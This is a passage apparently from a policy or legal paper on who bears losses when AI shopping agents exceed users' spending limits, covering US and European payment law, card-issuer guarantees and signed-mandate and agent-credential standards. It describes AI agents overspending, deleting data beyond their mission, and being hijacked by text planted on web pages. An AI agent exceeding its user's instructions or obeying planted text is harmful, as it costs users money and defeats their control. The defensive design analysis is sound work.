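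Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This laptop arrived as ordered, so the user would have to argue that they did not accept it, and the argument is strongest if they refused the parcel or sent it back unopened. If the card issuer upholds the dispute, it credits the $900 to the user, and Goodwin notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss. The merchant may get its laptop back, but it loses a sale that it handled correctly. A user who has worked on the laptop for a month has accepted it and would lose this dispute.

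Suppose the user is a small firm whose agent pays the merchant directly from the firm's bank account. Under Article 4A, the firm and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or signing key for each order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the firm even if nobody authorized it. The firm is not bound if it proves that the sender got access neither from someone the firm had entrusted with payments nor from a source the firm controlled. This exception covers a break-in at the bank, but not an order the agent sends with a key the firm gave it.

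The firm could have protected itself by telling the bank about the limit. Under Article 4A, a bank must also follow a customer's written instructions about which orders to accept, if it has a reasonable opportunity to act on them. If the firm had told the bank in writing to refuse any order above $600 from the agent, the bank would bear the loss.

The method of payment can therefore matter more than the user's instruction, and the user may have let the agent choose the method. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents seeking lower fees will pay in cryptocurrency or over new networks that lack these protections. The big card networks go beyond the law by promising cardholders zero liability, but that promise also covers only unauthorized transactions.

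### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Goodwin's view of Regulation E has a weak point. The exclusion covers transfers by a "person" to whom the consumer furnished the access device, but the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither.

On the reading that favors the user, the exclusion therefore doesn't apply. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, so the transfer was unauthorized and the bank must refund everything above the cap. Courts often interpret consumer protection statutes in the consumer's favor, which would support this reading. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns his fellow bank lawyers that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes without meaning to, such as when an agent uses a customer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets.

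On the reading that favors the bank, the person is the agent provider, because the user gave the card details to a company and the software is only how that company makes payments. The Consumer Bankers Association leaves the question open but warns of an "access device" trap, in which sharing a password or key with an agent could make the consumer liable for everything the agent spends.

The bank has the stronger argument here, because the word "person" appears in both the definition's basic requirement and its exclusion. Regulation E protects consumers only against transfers initiated by a person other than the consumer. If the agent is not a person, then either the provider or the user initiated the transfer. If the provider did, the exclusion applies because the user had furnished it with the card. If the user did, with the agent as a tool, the transfer was never unauthorized. The user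 wins only if the agent counts as a person under the basic requirement but not under the exclusion. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's agent as a tool concerned a different statute, but a bank could cite it in support.

The user can more easily dispute having "furnished" an access device if the agent paid with a payment token instead of the card itself. The regulation defines an access device as something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and a token that works only for the agent may not qualify. The user could then argue that the provider made an unauthorized transfer with something the user never handed over. A bank would answer that enrolling the card amounted to furnishing an access device.

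Fraud can also defeat the exclusion. A transfer is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, and Lande asks whether a consumer could claim to have shared a card on the false premise that the agent would never buy 260 of anything. A malfunction alone isn't fraud, so this claim requires that the provider lied about its agent's limits. The user has a stronger case if the agent was hijacked. If a stranger plants text on a web page that makes the agent send $900, the user can argue that the stranger initiated the transfer and that nobody furnished the stranger with an access device.

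Whichever reading is right, the user can't both keep the laptop and recover the money. Lande points out that a transfer counts as unauthorized only if the consumer received no benefit from it. The Consumer Bankers Association gets this backwards in its paper, treating a benefit to the consumer as a reason to lift the exclusion. Regulation Z has the same condition, and courts can apply it strictly. The Association cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. The court held that he had benefited and so could not call the charges unauthorized.

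A regulator could settle the question by adding a sentence to the official commentary, but none has done so. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. In a June speech, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow indicated that New York's financial regulator is still working out how its consumer protections should apply (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*).

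### The European and British rules

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have no equivalent of the American exclusion. Under both, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If someone misused a lost or stolen card, the user bears at most €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK. For most online purchases, the UK rules make the user bear none of the loss unless the user acted fraudulently.

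The user could still lose the laptop dispute. For most online card payments, European and British banks must check the payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the check to the exact amount and recipient. A user who personally approved a €900 payment consented to it, whatever limit they had given the agent. If the agent passed the check alone, using codes the user had shared, the payment looks unauthorized. But an EU bank could refuse a refund by showing that sharing the codes was grossly negligent, and the user would then bear the whole €900. In the United States, carelessness doesn't remove Regulation E's caps on a customer's liability, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the debit card.

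Another European rule fits agents well. It covers a payer who authorizes a merchant to charge a card later without fixing the amount. If the charge is higher than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer can generally reclaim the full amount within eight weeks. The bank must consider the payer's past spending and the circumstances, so the $600 limit could become relevant after all. The rule would not help a user who approved the exact amount at checkout.

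The simplest answer in Europe comes from the law of online sales. Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually return goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The user sends the laptop back, perhaps paying the postage, and nobody has to decide what the agent had permission to do. The merchant pays to handle the return and may have to resell the laptop at a discount. The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, or hotel rooms and event tickets for particular dates, so it won't help with much of what people ask agents to book.

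### Banks or users

In a letter to Representative Maxine Waters, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged Congress to reject safe harbors for companies that use AI and any federal override of state consumer protection laws. It argued that such exemptions shift the cost of misconduct from companies to the people they hurt. The center also asked Congress to keep consumers protected as companies deploy AI agents. In the laptop case, that principle suggests keeping Regulation E's caps, so the bank would bear at least $850 of the loss if the user reported it promptly.

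Making banks pay would encourage them to take care, but they have few ways to do so. A bank can't correct the agent's software and usually can't see the user's instruction. It can offer customers spending limits for agents, or it can refuse agents altogether, which some banks have begun to do. Hong's *"You don't want rogue agents"* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to or acting on customers' accounts. The bank also stops agents from shopping with credit cards that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

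JPMorgan chief executive Jamie Dimon gave security as the reason for blocking some credential-sharing services that let AI agents move money, so the block isn't proof that banks fear liability under Regulation E. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that some agents in customers' accounts appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, lists Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among other banks that lock agents out. He argues that customers who share their passwords anyway may now carry the losses.

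Making banks pay creates a risk of false claims. A customer who regrets buying a $900 laptop could falsely claim to have set a $600 limit, and the bank would have no record to contradict it. The no-benefit condition discourages this for goods, since the customer has to give up the laptop. It is less effective for a flight or a concert, because the customer can complain after using the ticket. Merchants would suffer too, because banks would try to recover the refunds from them through chargebacks.

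The Consumer Bankers Association argues that immediate changes to the law may be unnecessary, and suggests that the industry write private rules that bind AI developers as well as merchants and banks. Card networks set a precedent when they adopted zero liability for cardholders without a legal duty to do so, and funded it with fees charged to merchants. Visa has started making rules for agents, which, according to Goodwin, require companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records. A company that follows these rules avoids network fines, but a user can still sue it.

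Until such private rules cover losses, a debit card user bears most of the loss from an agent's overspending, which suits the association's members. Merchants keep their sales, and a user gains nothing against the bank by falsely claiming to have set a limit. Users also have a reason to be careful about which agent they trust and how much money it can access. However, they can't inspect or repair the software, and the provider, which can, has little financial reason to do so if each loss falls on a different customer and none is worth a lawsuit. Participants in the symposium that led to the paper doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against providers, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that block class actions.

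### Charging the agent provider

The New York enforcement attorney's proposal to charge the loss to AI providers, which PYMNTS reported, would encourage care more than any other proposal so far, because the provider can prevent the mistake most easily. Comparing a $900 purchase with a $600 limit before checkout takes one line of code. The merchant would keep its sale, and the bank would not have to guess what its customer had told the agent.

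Under this rule, somebody still has to establish what the instructions were before deciding that the software exceeded them, although in the laptop dispute that means finding a single number. The provider has the conversation, so it could show that a user had invented a limit. But it also controls that record and would now lose money whenever the record supports the user's claim. Lawmakers could avoid the inquiry by making providers refund any purchase that the user rejects within a week, but providers would then be insuring customers against changes of mind.

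Providers would pass on some of the cost. They might charge more, refuse vague tasks, or ask for confirmation so often that the agent saves little time. Some participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability. They also noted that if a consumer builds an agent without a provider, there is nobody else to bear the loss. A small provider might go bankrupt after one bad software update. One participant suggested that states license AI providers and require surety bonds, so that there would be money to pay claims. But licensing is slow, according to the paper, and a money transmitter can spend more than $1 million and two years getting licenses in 49 states.

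A user can already sue a provider, but the legal grounds are uncertain. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes how providers use their terms to disclaim responsibility for purchases. It adds that a court might find a term unconscionable and refuse to enforce it if it puts the entire risk on the user. PYMNTS, citing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that a user could also allege that the agent was defectively designed, lacked safeguards or came without adequate warnings. Those claims fit injuries better than overspending, because American product liability law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses. The attorney's proposal would give the user a claim worth making over a $900 laptop, which current law mostly doesn't.

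### A card issuer's guarantee

American Express has promised to absorb some of these losses voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that the company was announcing purchase protection for mistakes by registered AI agents, along with a kit for agent developers. Luke Gebb, who runs its innovation work, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the cardholder and the merchant when only the agent was at fault.

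The company's own page, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, describes the protection as something it will offer in the future, with full terms to follow. It lists these conditions:

- The user must have a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express a statement of what the user wants to buy, which the user has authenticated.
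- The purchase must deviate from that statement.
- The user must first try to return the purchase, where a return is possible.

The laptop should qualify if the agent had sent American Express the $600 limit. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs that the mistake directly caused, so a user who couldn't return the laptop would recover the $900. An executive gave This Week in Fintech a similar example of a cardholder who wants a flight once its price falls below a certain level. American Express stores that instruction and uses it to decide whether to approve the payment, so it may stop an agent from overspending.

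American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, and its page gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. An order for "the usual" toner could fail for the same reason. This exclusion gives users a reason to state limits that somebody can check. False claims are also difficult, because American Express already holds the original instruction and a user can't invent a limit after the purchase. Merchants do better than in a chargeback, although they may still have to take the goods back. Providers have to register and share instructions for their customers to be covered, but the published conditions don't require them to reimburse American Express. The guarantee may not last, because American Express reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

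The protection will matter less for agents that ask before every purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, the first agent service to use the American Express kit, reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers in December, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). Each approval creates a record of the authorized purchase, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026). If a user asked for a $600 laptop and then approved a $900 one without noticing the price, the record would show $900. If American Express treated that approval as the user's instruction, it would find no deviation to cover.

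## Relying on signed purchase mandates

American Express can offer to cover an agent's mistakes because it receives the user's instruction before the agent pays. Supporters of signed mandates want a similar record for every purchase an agent makes. The user signs limits, software checks each proposed purchase against them before payment, and an arbiter can repeat the check if the user complains. If the user signed a $100 cap, the agent was authorized to make a $95 purchase but not a $120 one. The arbiter doesn't have to decide how a sensible assistant would have read a chat message, as they would under agency law.

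Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in and proving identity. The overview of AP2 version 0.2 gives the protocol's guiding principle as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", meaning that payments should rest on signed proof of what the user approved because a language model may misinterpret a request.

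### Who does what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent may do.
- The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment credential for a purchase.
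- The merchant sets the price, signs the order and fulfills it.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code with no language model involved. Every check of a mandate must too, even at a shop whose sales assistant is a chatbot. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the design assumes nobody can prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. The design therefore treats every language model in the transaction, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. The limits are supposed to hold even if a stranger has hijacked that agent.

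One company may play several or all of these roles. If the agent provider also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, the company whose agent overspent also recorded the user's limits and had to enforce them. An arbiter should find out early who played which role.

### What the user signs

AP2 uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate, which goes to the merchant, covers what the agent buys. The Payment Mandate, which goes to the wallet, the payment processor and the card network if one is involved, covers the payment. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items, prices and terms. Both mandates contain the hash of that signed checkout, so there is a visible mismatch if someone attaches either mandate to a different order.

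When the user is present, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The resulting mandates are "closed", meaning they apply to only one order. This is close to ordinary online shopping, and according to AP2, a traditional checkout can often replace it.

In autonomous mode, the user leaves before the agent has found anything to buy, so the user approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. These mandates also contain the agent's public key. Once the agent has an order that seems to fit the limits, it writes closed mandates for it, signs them with its private key, and sends them with the open ones. A thief who copied the open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

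The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, whether they accept or reject the mandate. Each receipt contains the time, the outcome and the hash of the closed mandate.

These hashes help show when the provider wrote a limit, which a signature alone can't do. The closed Payment Mandate contains hashes of the open mandate and the merchant's signed checkout, and the payment receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate. If the provider later swaps the open mandate for a version with a $150 cap, the new version's hash won't match the one in the closed mandate. If the provider also writes a new closed mandate, that mandate's hash won't match the one in the receipt, and the provider can't sign a new receipt in the processor's name. This protection depends on the processor being a separate company and on somebody keeping the receipt.

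The signature on the user's approval may be the agent provider's. Under AP2, the trusted surface can sign with the key for a digital credential that an outside issuer gave the user. Alternatively, the provider can sign with its own key once its app has obtained the user's consent. The hashes stop a provider from changing the limits after a purchase, but not from recording the wrong limits beforehand. A provider-signed mandate is reasonable evidence in a dispute between the user and the merchant, but it is weaker evidence if the user is accusing the provider, because the provider made the record itself.

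### Shoes at $95 and at $120

AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Suppose the user sets a $100 cap and leaves. The open Checkout Mandate lists one pair of a specific shoe from a specific shop. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of 10,000 cents, names the shop as the only allowed payee, and contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate. The table shows how AP2's checks should treat a signed checkout for $95 and another for $120.

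| Who checks, and what | $95 checkout | $120 checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet, and the card network if involved: are the amount and payee within the limits? | Passes; the wallet releases a payment credential | Fails on the amount; the agent gets a receipt with an error and no credential |
| Merchant: is this the current checkout, with the right shoe, quantity and shop? | Passes; the merchant goes on to take payment | Would pass |
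| Payment processor: is the credential for this checkout? | Passes; the payment goes through | Would pass, if the wallet had wrongly issued a credential for it |

The wallet should therefore have refused the $120 checkout. The merchant's check can't catch the overspending, because AP2's Checkout Mandate defines only two kinds of limit, on merchants and on items. The price cap belongs to the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't normally receive. A card network that receives the Payment Mandate has the same duty as the wallet. AP2 also lists the payment processor as one of the mandate's verifiers, so a careful processor could catch the error too. But the rule for processors requires only that the credential fit the checkout.

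The agent should not have signed a $120 order either. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. But the wallet can't rely on that check, because the design assumes that the agent may be compromised.

AP2 has one error for a mandate that doesn't cover the requested purchase and another for a limit that the checker can't evaluate. The first ends the attempt, while the second can bring the user back to approve the order. A $120 price against a $100 cap calls for the first error, because the wallet can evaluate the cap and the price exceeds it.

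Software can misread even a limit this simple. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and its full example uses 20000 for a cap of $200. But a shorter example on the same page gives the maximum as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet that mixed up the units could read a $100 cap as $1 or as $10,000. The signature would still be valid, and the arbiter would have to decide whether the number meant dollars or cents.

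Suppose next that the agent buys the $95 shoes twice. Both purchases can pass every check in the table. To prevent this, AP2 relies mainly on the agent's ordinary code, which should not sign a second order until a receipt shows that the first one failed. Wallets, networks and processors may reject duplicates but don't have to. An arbiter who sees the records of only one purchase will conclude, correctly, that it was within the limits. The arbiter needs the records of both purchases to understand the user's complaint.

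A related problem arises when a user changes their mind and tells the agent in chat to stop looking for shoes. The agent's actual authority then ends, but the open mandates remain valid until they expire. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Its sample mandates last an hour, which is too short for an agent waiting for a price to fall. The documentation also recommends that the agent let users manage their active mandates, but it treats management through a separate wallet app as out of scope. A wallet that was not notified of the cancellation would approve a $95 purchase the next day, and the signed record would include the user's permission but not its withdrawal.

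If the wallet fails to block the $120 sale, the mandate shows that the agent lacked actual authority, but that doesn't guarantee the user a refund from the shop. As with the $45 shirt, a merchant that never saw the cap would have a good argument from apparent authority, and the user would have to pursue the wallet or the agent provider. AP2's design makes this outcome more likely because it gives each company only the information needed for its own check. That limit is sensible, since a shop that knew the buyer would pay $100 might never offer the shoes at $95. A merchant that processes its own payments could also receive the Payment Mandate, and would then find it much harder to deny knowing the cap.

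### Verifying the record after a complaint

The AP2 specification requires five steps when someone verifies mandates for a dispute:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate under the merchant's rules, which cover the signatures, the checkout hash and any limits on items and shops.
2. Compute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout afresh from the checkout itself.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
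4. Verify the Payment Mandate under the payment processor's rules, using the checkout hash from the Checkout Mandate.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

The $95 purchase passes all five steps. The $120 purchase can pass them too, because step 4 applies the processor's rule, which checks whether the credential fits the checkout, and not the wallet's rule, which compares the amount with the cap. The steps establish that the records are genuine and belong together. According to AP2, their contents can then serve as evidence of what the user and each role saw. The arbiter still has to compare the cap of 10,000 with the charge of 12,000. Software that ran only the five steps could report that nothing was wrong.

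No step expressly compares the amount in the Payment Mandate with the total in the merchant's checkout, either. A faulty or hijacked agent could sign a Payment Mandate for $95 and attach it to the $120 checkout. The wallet would receive an acceptable amount and a hash that doesn't reveal the price. If the wallet had limited the credential to $95, the mismatch might surface when the merchant tried to charge $120, but an arbiter should still compare the two figures.

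The records would also help show who was at fault for the $120 shoe purchase. If the open mandate contains the cap, the closed mandate contains the higher amount, and the payment receipt records a success, then the wallet either didn't compare the two amounts or ignored the result. A bank can learn far less from an ordinary card record today.

Before the records can be used in a dispute, someone has to produce them, and AP2 specifies little about how. The Checkout Mandate and its receipt may be available from the agent or the merchant, and the Payment Mandate and its receipt from the agent, the wallet, the network or the processor. A bank handling a complaint would therefore tend to have the payment records but need to get the checkout records from someone else. The specification suggests that an automated request could use the hash of the checkout as a reference number, but it doesn't define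 such a request. It leaves out of scope how to use the evidence in a dispute, how long to keep it, and how to retrieve it.

The storage format matters as well as the length of storage. According to the documentation, companies need to keep each mandate in its original encoded form, along with any fields its holder disclosed. A merchant that copied the order into a readable database and discarded the original could not recompute the hashes, even if every word of the copy were correct.

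### The dispute scenarios in version 0.1

Version 0.1 of AP2 used different mandates. The user signed a Cart Mandate to approve a finished order, or an Intent Mandate to let the agent buy in the user's absence. A separate Payment Mandate told the network and the bank that an agent was involved. This version included a table of likely disputes and the main evidence for each, restated here:

| Dispute | Main evidence |
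|---|---|
| The user makes a purchase, then falsely reports fraud to get a refund | The Cart or Intent Mandate that the user signed |
| The agent picks the wrong item, such as blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the final cart | The signed Cart Mandate, which shows the wrong item |
| The agent buys the wrong item or exceeds the budget without the user's approval | The difference between the Intent Mandate and the cart |
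| The merchant takes payment but does not deliver | A valid mandate and proof of payment, with no proof of shipping or service |
| A fraudster takes over the account and shops through the user's agent | Signs of how the person authenticated during the session and when signing |
| An attacker alters the order in transit, for instance by changing the address | Checks of the signatures and of whether the data changed |

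The $120 shoes belong in the third row. The evidence there would prove the overspending, but the table doesn't show who pays for it. AP2 introduces the table as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only evidence and is described as a guide, not a binding contract. Each card network writes its own liability rules.

Under the accompanying principles, which are a little more specific, accountability should stay close to existing rules, follow the signed evidence, and nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer. It should fall on the agent only if it got a "load bearing decision" wrong. AP2's example is a purchase after an account takeover, but ignoring a $100 cap seems to qualify at least as well. Someone would still have to decide whether "the agent" means the agent's provider, which is not listed among the parties normally responsible.

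The evidence in the table is strongest against a user who personally approved the blue shoes and now blames the agent. In an account takeover, it may be nearly worthless by itself, because a fraudster who controls the user's phone can produce a valid signature. If the shoes never arrived, the delivery record matters much more than the mandate.

Version 0.2 replaced the Cart and Intent Mandates with open and closed forms of the Checkout and Payment Mandates, and its specification has no equivalent table. Version 0.2 also fully specifies autonomous purchases, which version 0.1 had only outlined. The Intent Mandate could include a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, which the user signed and the merchant received. The newer mandates have no field for it. They list limits that software can test, and a checker must reject any limit it doesn't recognize.

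The change makes automatic checks more reliable but removes some useful evidence. In the toner dispute, a signed sentence about what "the usual" meant would have helped an arbiter more than a product number. In the shoe purchase, a merchant that had received a version 0.1 Intent Mandate with a $100 budget could hardly have claimed to believe that $120 was acceptable.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

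In March 2026, Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification with sample code for a related system it developed with Google. VI builds its record in three layers, each signed with a key authorized by the layer above.

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the card's last four digits, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
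| 2 | The user's device | With the user present, the final order and payment; in autonomous mode, the limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes with the user present; 24 hours to 30 days in autonomous mode |
| 3 | The agent, in autonomous mode only | The final payment for the network and the final checkout for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Because the user's device signs the limits, this record is better evidence against an agent provider than an AP2 mandate that the provider signed itself. The provider can't create the signature on its own servers without the device's key, although the user can still argue that the screen showed different limits.

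Under the specification, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent buys, while the product's name, brand, color and size are only descriptive. A $100 cap would block the $120 shoes, but describing the shoes as blue and size 9 would not by itself make any program reject a red pair. An arbiter could still read the signed description afterwards and find that the agent had bought the wrong pair. AP2 can enforce such details if the shop gives each variation its own product number. In AP2's sample mandate, the product number for a pair of sneakers includes the size.

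Both systems use selective disclosure to protect the user's privacy. The signed record contains hashes in place of the private fields, and the holder reveals only the fields that a particular company needs. The company hashes what it receives and compares the result with the signed record. In Mastercard's system, the network sees only the payment and the merchant only the checkout, with a shared hash connecting the two. This works well during the sale, but an arbiter may need all the fields, and a hidden field can't be recovered from its hash if nobody kept the original text.

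The specification puts dispute resolution and compliance with payment regulations out of scope, although Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the system in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a clear audit trail with which the parties can resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The record can prove that the user capped the price at $100, but Mastercard's network rules would have to establish who pays the extra $20.

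### How far mandates are in use

At the end of 2026, people are buying a good deal through agents, but there is little sign that those purchases normally involve signed mandates. According to Meta figures cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), 10 million people in the US downloaded the company's Muse agent within 40 days, and purchases through it averaged over $200. Yet in October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorized. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, was still developing a way for them to do so.

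Google is cautious about AP2 in its documentation. Its sample programs imitate payment companies instead of connecting to real ones, and it expects the protocol to become critical "in the near future", when users hand over whole purchases to agents. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI services, includes AP2 mandates as an extension that platforms can declare support for, as a sample UCP profile shows. A shop can therefore adopt UCP without asking for a mandate. Mastercard said in March that it would build Verifiable Intent into its agent payment service in the coming months, but the public draft was still at version 0.1 in the spring.

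The systems also have to work together before an arbiter can count on finding a mandate. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes a September effort to connect the competing designs. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one. In a World Economic Forum article that month, Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, said the question of who is really behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, was unresolved. World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) presents common standards as the answer.

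Until shops generally require mandates, the lack of one proves very little. In Luitel's shirt example, the purchase would have no mandate. A wallet that followed AP2 would block the payment, and the missing mandate would be strong evidence for the user. But an agent working in the user's logged-in account, with a card saved at the shop, can check out without using such a wallet. AP2 includes an error message for sellers that don't support mandates, after which the agent may fall back on an ordinary checkout. The shop would then have a valid order and no mandate, as it would if the user had bought the shirt themselves.

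## Relying on agent identity and delegation credentials

When an agent orders through a user's logged-in account, the shop may not know that an agent was involved. Supporters of delegation credentials want to fix this first, because they think an arbiter has to know which agent acted and who authorized it before judging whether it exceeded its authority. They want the agent to carry a credential that identifies both, and to present it to every shop, mail server or other agent it deals with. AP2's mandates cover only purchases, but a delegation credential could also accompany an email or a database change.

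### Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

Tobin South of MIT and seven colleagues set out a detailed version of this idea in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one company, the OpenID provider, confirm to other sites who a user is. Their design has three tokens:

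- The user's ID token identifies the user. The OpenID provider signs it, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes.

The delegation token should also give an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. It can include a summary of the agent's goal and limits. A shop that receives the tokens checks their signatures and confirms that their references match. The shop can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for, and what that user has permitted.

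Suppose the delegation token in Luitel's shirt dispute had allowed the agent to browse but not to buy. The retailer would have had to ignore the token to accept the order, so it could hardly claim afterwards that the agent seemed to have authority. A price cap in the token would defeat that argument in the same way, but it would also show the retailer how much the user was willing to pay.

The agent-ID token can also show the other side what the agent can't do. South and colleagues describe a text-only agent that helps a doctor with diagnoses and logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a video assessment it can't process, and the agent produces a diagnosis without the video. A token listing this limitation would have let the portal request a human review. The portal's operator would also find it harder to claim later that it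 reasonably relied on the agent.

Someone still has to turn the user's instruction into limits that software can check. South and colleagues don't consider ordinary language reliable enough to enforce by itself, so they suggest that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, which the user then reviews. They would base the rules mainly on resources, such as folders, accounts and tools, because software can list those more easily than tasks. In the shirt example, it would have been enough to let the agent read the catalog but not use the checkout, but a list of resources can't specify which toner the user means by "the usual".

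An agent provider could register each new agent with the OpenID provider automatically. If the agent provider's app also held the user's key for signing delegation tokens, the agent provider could create the whole set of tokens. Those tokens would be as weak against the agent provider as an AP2 mandate that it signed itself.

### Grants under the IETF draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a design with fewer new parts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) that combines existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the drafters' side, explains the choice: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." According to the IETF's tracking page, its working group on software identity,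 WIMSE, has adopted the draft, which now continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is not yet a standard, and the details may change from the July version described here.

Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one identifier, tied to a cryptographic key so that another program can't claim it. The draft warns against static API keys, which work like passwords that anyone can copy and don't show who is using them. It also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that text planted on a web page can't trick the model into revealing them. This makes a stolen key a less likely explanation for a disputed order, but planted text could still hijack the agent by getting it to place the order with its own valid credentials.

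An agent can get an access token in two ways, and the difference matters to an arbiter. In the first, the user approves access as in any OAuth grant, but the agent must also prove its identity before the authorization server issues the token. The token names the agent in one field and the user in another.

In the second, the agent proves its identity to the server and obtains a token on its own behalf, with no user taking part. Suppose a firm's agent uses such a token to delete a customer database. The token shows that the server's rules allowed the agent to delete things, but it is no evidence that anyone at the firm asked for the deletion. The firm's lawyers would need to find out who wrote those rules and what task the agent was working on.

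AIMS calls that task the agent's "mission". It expects a planning step to convert the mission into a list of permissions before the agent asks for them, but leaves the conversion method out of scope. If a user says "tidy my inbox" and the planning step produces a request to read and delete mail, the resulting grant proves that the user approved deletion in general, but not that tidying included deleting ten years of tax correspondence. Under AIMS, clicking to confirm that deletion in the agent's own chat window wouldn't authorize it unless the server had issued a matching grant.

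A transaction token can be tied more closely to the disputed act. A service creates this short-lived token from an access token and passes it among its own internal programs. The token can be bound to details such as the amount, and it doesn't work for a different transaction. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that would name the acting agent in one field and the principal in another, so that the service's internal records would list them separately.

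### Expiry and revocation

AIMS requires an expiry time on every agent credential and recommends a short one. A short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals a credential, and the draft treats it as an alternative to revoking credentials one by one. But a user can still change their mind before even a short-lived credential expires.

Suppose the server issues a ten-minute access token at 2:00. The user withdraws permission at 2:03, the provider learns of it immediately, and the agent places an order anyway at 2:06. The agent has had no actual authority for three minutes. Whether the shop accepts the order depends on how it checks tokens:

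- If the shop checks only the signature and the expiry time, it accepts the order.
- If it asks the authorization server about each token, it learns that the token is no longer active and refuses the order.
- If it subscribes to revocation notices and has received one, AIMS requires it to stop accepting the token without undue delay.

AIMS makes the subscription optional. A shop could still hold the user to the order through apparent authority if it never heard about the withdrawal, but not if it had received the notice at 2:04. The arbiter therefore needs to know both when the user withdrew permission and when the news reached the shop.

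A recent token can also make the user's approval look recent when it isn't. As South and colleagues point out, OAuth's designers wanted applications to keep their access after the user had left. An agent may therefore present a five-minute-old token under a grant the user approved months earlier. The date of the grant is better evidence of what the user had in mind than the date of the token.

### When one agent hires another

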